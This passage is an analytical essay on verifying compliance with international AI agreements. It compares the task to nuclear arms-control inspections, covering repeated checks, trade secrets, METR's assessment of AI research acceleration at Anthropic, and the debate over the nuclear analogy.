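AI could also do some of the inspecting. If both sides trusted its judgement, a language model in a sealed environment could come close to Sastre's imaginary expert by reading secret code and then being erased. Daley warns that better AI analysis would help the verifier detect cheating but also infer secrets from harmless-looking data, and that AI would give the prover new ways to hide. On balance this difference makes verification harder, because simple hardware is no longer enough.

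### Constant operation

A warhead is dismantled only once, so if inspectors lose track of the plutonium, as they did in the NuDiVe exercise, they can't repeat the test on the original object. An AI company trains and runs models all the time, so a verifier who finds nothing today can check again tomorrow, and a cheater who needs large amounts of computing has to escape every check.

Repeated checks can also leak more information than a single check. Daley argues that even if each report contains only totals, a long series could show how often a company runs experiments and how reliable its computers are. A rival could keep the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The preloaded neutron detectors had a similar problem, since a misalignment too small to notice in one inspection became obvious after a thousand.

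Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan in which evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company, with continuous access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing. They would see the work itself, unlike the Americans at Votkinsk, who stayed at the factory gate. But the company would be inviting them in, so the plan does not show that a rival government could get the same access.

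The pace of change is a bigger problem. Pantex took about five years to approve and introduce one radio tag, and Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for a nuclear test ban. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in about a year. Constant operation makes lasting, large-scale cheating easier to catch, but the models may be obsolete before the parties finish testing the equipment meant to check them.

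### Companies with fresh secrets

Warhead designs can stay secret for decades because they remain useful for decades. AI companies' secrets are newer, and rivals could use them within weeks. This limited what METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, could publish when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers".

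This worked rather like an information barrier, except that people at METR, instead of a machine, examined the secret material and reported their conclusions to the public. But a barrier works best when the measurement has a clear meaning, and METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could not check which interpretation METR had chosen, or why.

AI companies' secrets also lose value as they age. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5, even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. A company could commit to its records now and open them a year later, when they would be worth less to rivals. That would be too late to prevent a dangerous training run, but it could expose a false report. Customers' messages need longer protection, and the company isn't entitled to waive their confidentiality.

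Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what nuclear-armed states can reveal about their warheads. AI has no equivalent rule, and a company can choose to show an auditor its trade secrets. Baker also points out that nuclear inspections have long covered businesses as well as governments, and that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear facilities. These factors probably make inspections by a trusted auditor easier, but they help much less between the United States and China, whose governments might treat the same models as military secrets.

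### The dispute over the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Critics of such work object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, involves many private companies and is changing quickly. They also say that people disagree about its risks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology.

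Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and helps people avoid methods that are unlikely to work. Cankaya's advice not to wait for a chip that both sides trust is a good example of this last use. Hatz also describes a study of American nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing more complex technology requires more trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. That lesson applies directly to AI inspections. But Hatz selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so the review is better evidence of how the comparison can help than of how often it misleads.

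Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche criticised the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Panda nevertheless considers verification one of the areas where nuclear experience offers useful guidance. The two positions are compatible, because companies that already kept reliable records for their own governments could show them to a foreign verifier.

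Daley borrows methods from arms control but doubts that the strategic situation is the same. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to let a rival monitor it. Daley also describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, leaving doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

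The nuclear test ban gives some support for this. Opponents stressed that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. To slow the circle, Daley wants independent teams to test such doubts against agreed threats, and the inspected side to be able to verify what monitoring systems collect and keep.

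In the most optimistic reading of the history, Baker (2023) finds that each foreseeable obstacle to verifying large-scale AI training, including secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents, could become no worse than one that nuclear inspectors had managed. This would require secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and a limited system that governments could expand quickly, just as American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker notes that the strongest system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure.

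That record is encouraging but short. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under these systems, and the count excludes any that went undetected. If there were three attempts, a system that caught only 37 percent of violations would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all three. The successes also came from counting missiles, accounting for nuclear material and detecting explosions, because no treaty has required inspectors to confirm that a warhead was genuine. They are therefore stronger evidence that governments could count chips and monitor declared data centres, and weaker evidence that a verifier could judge a secret model without learning how it works.
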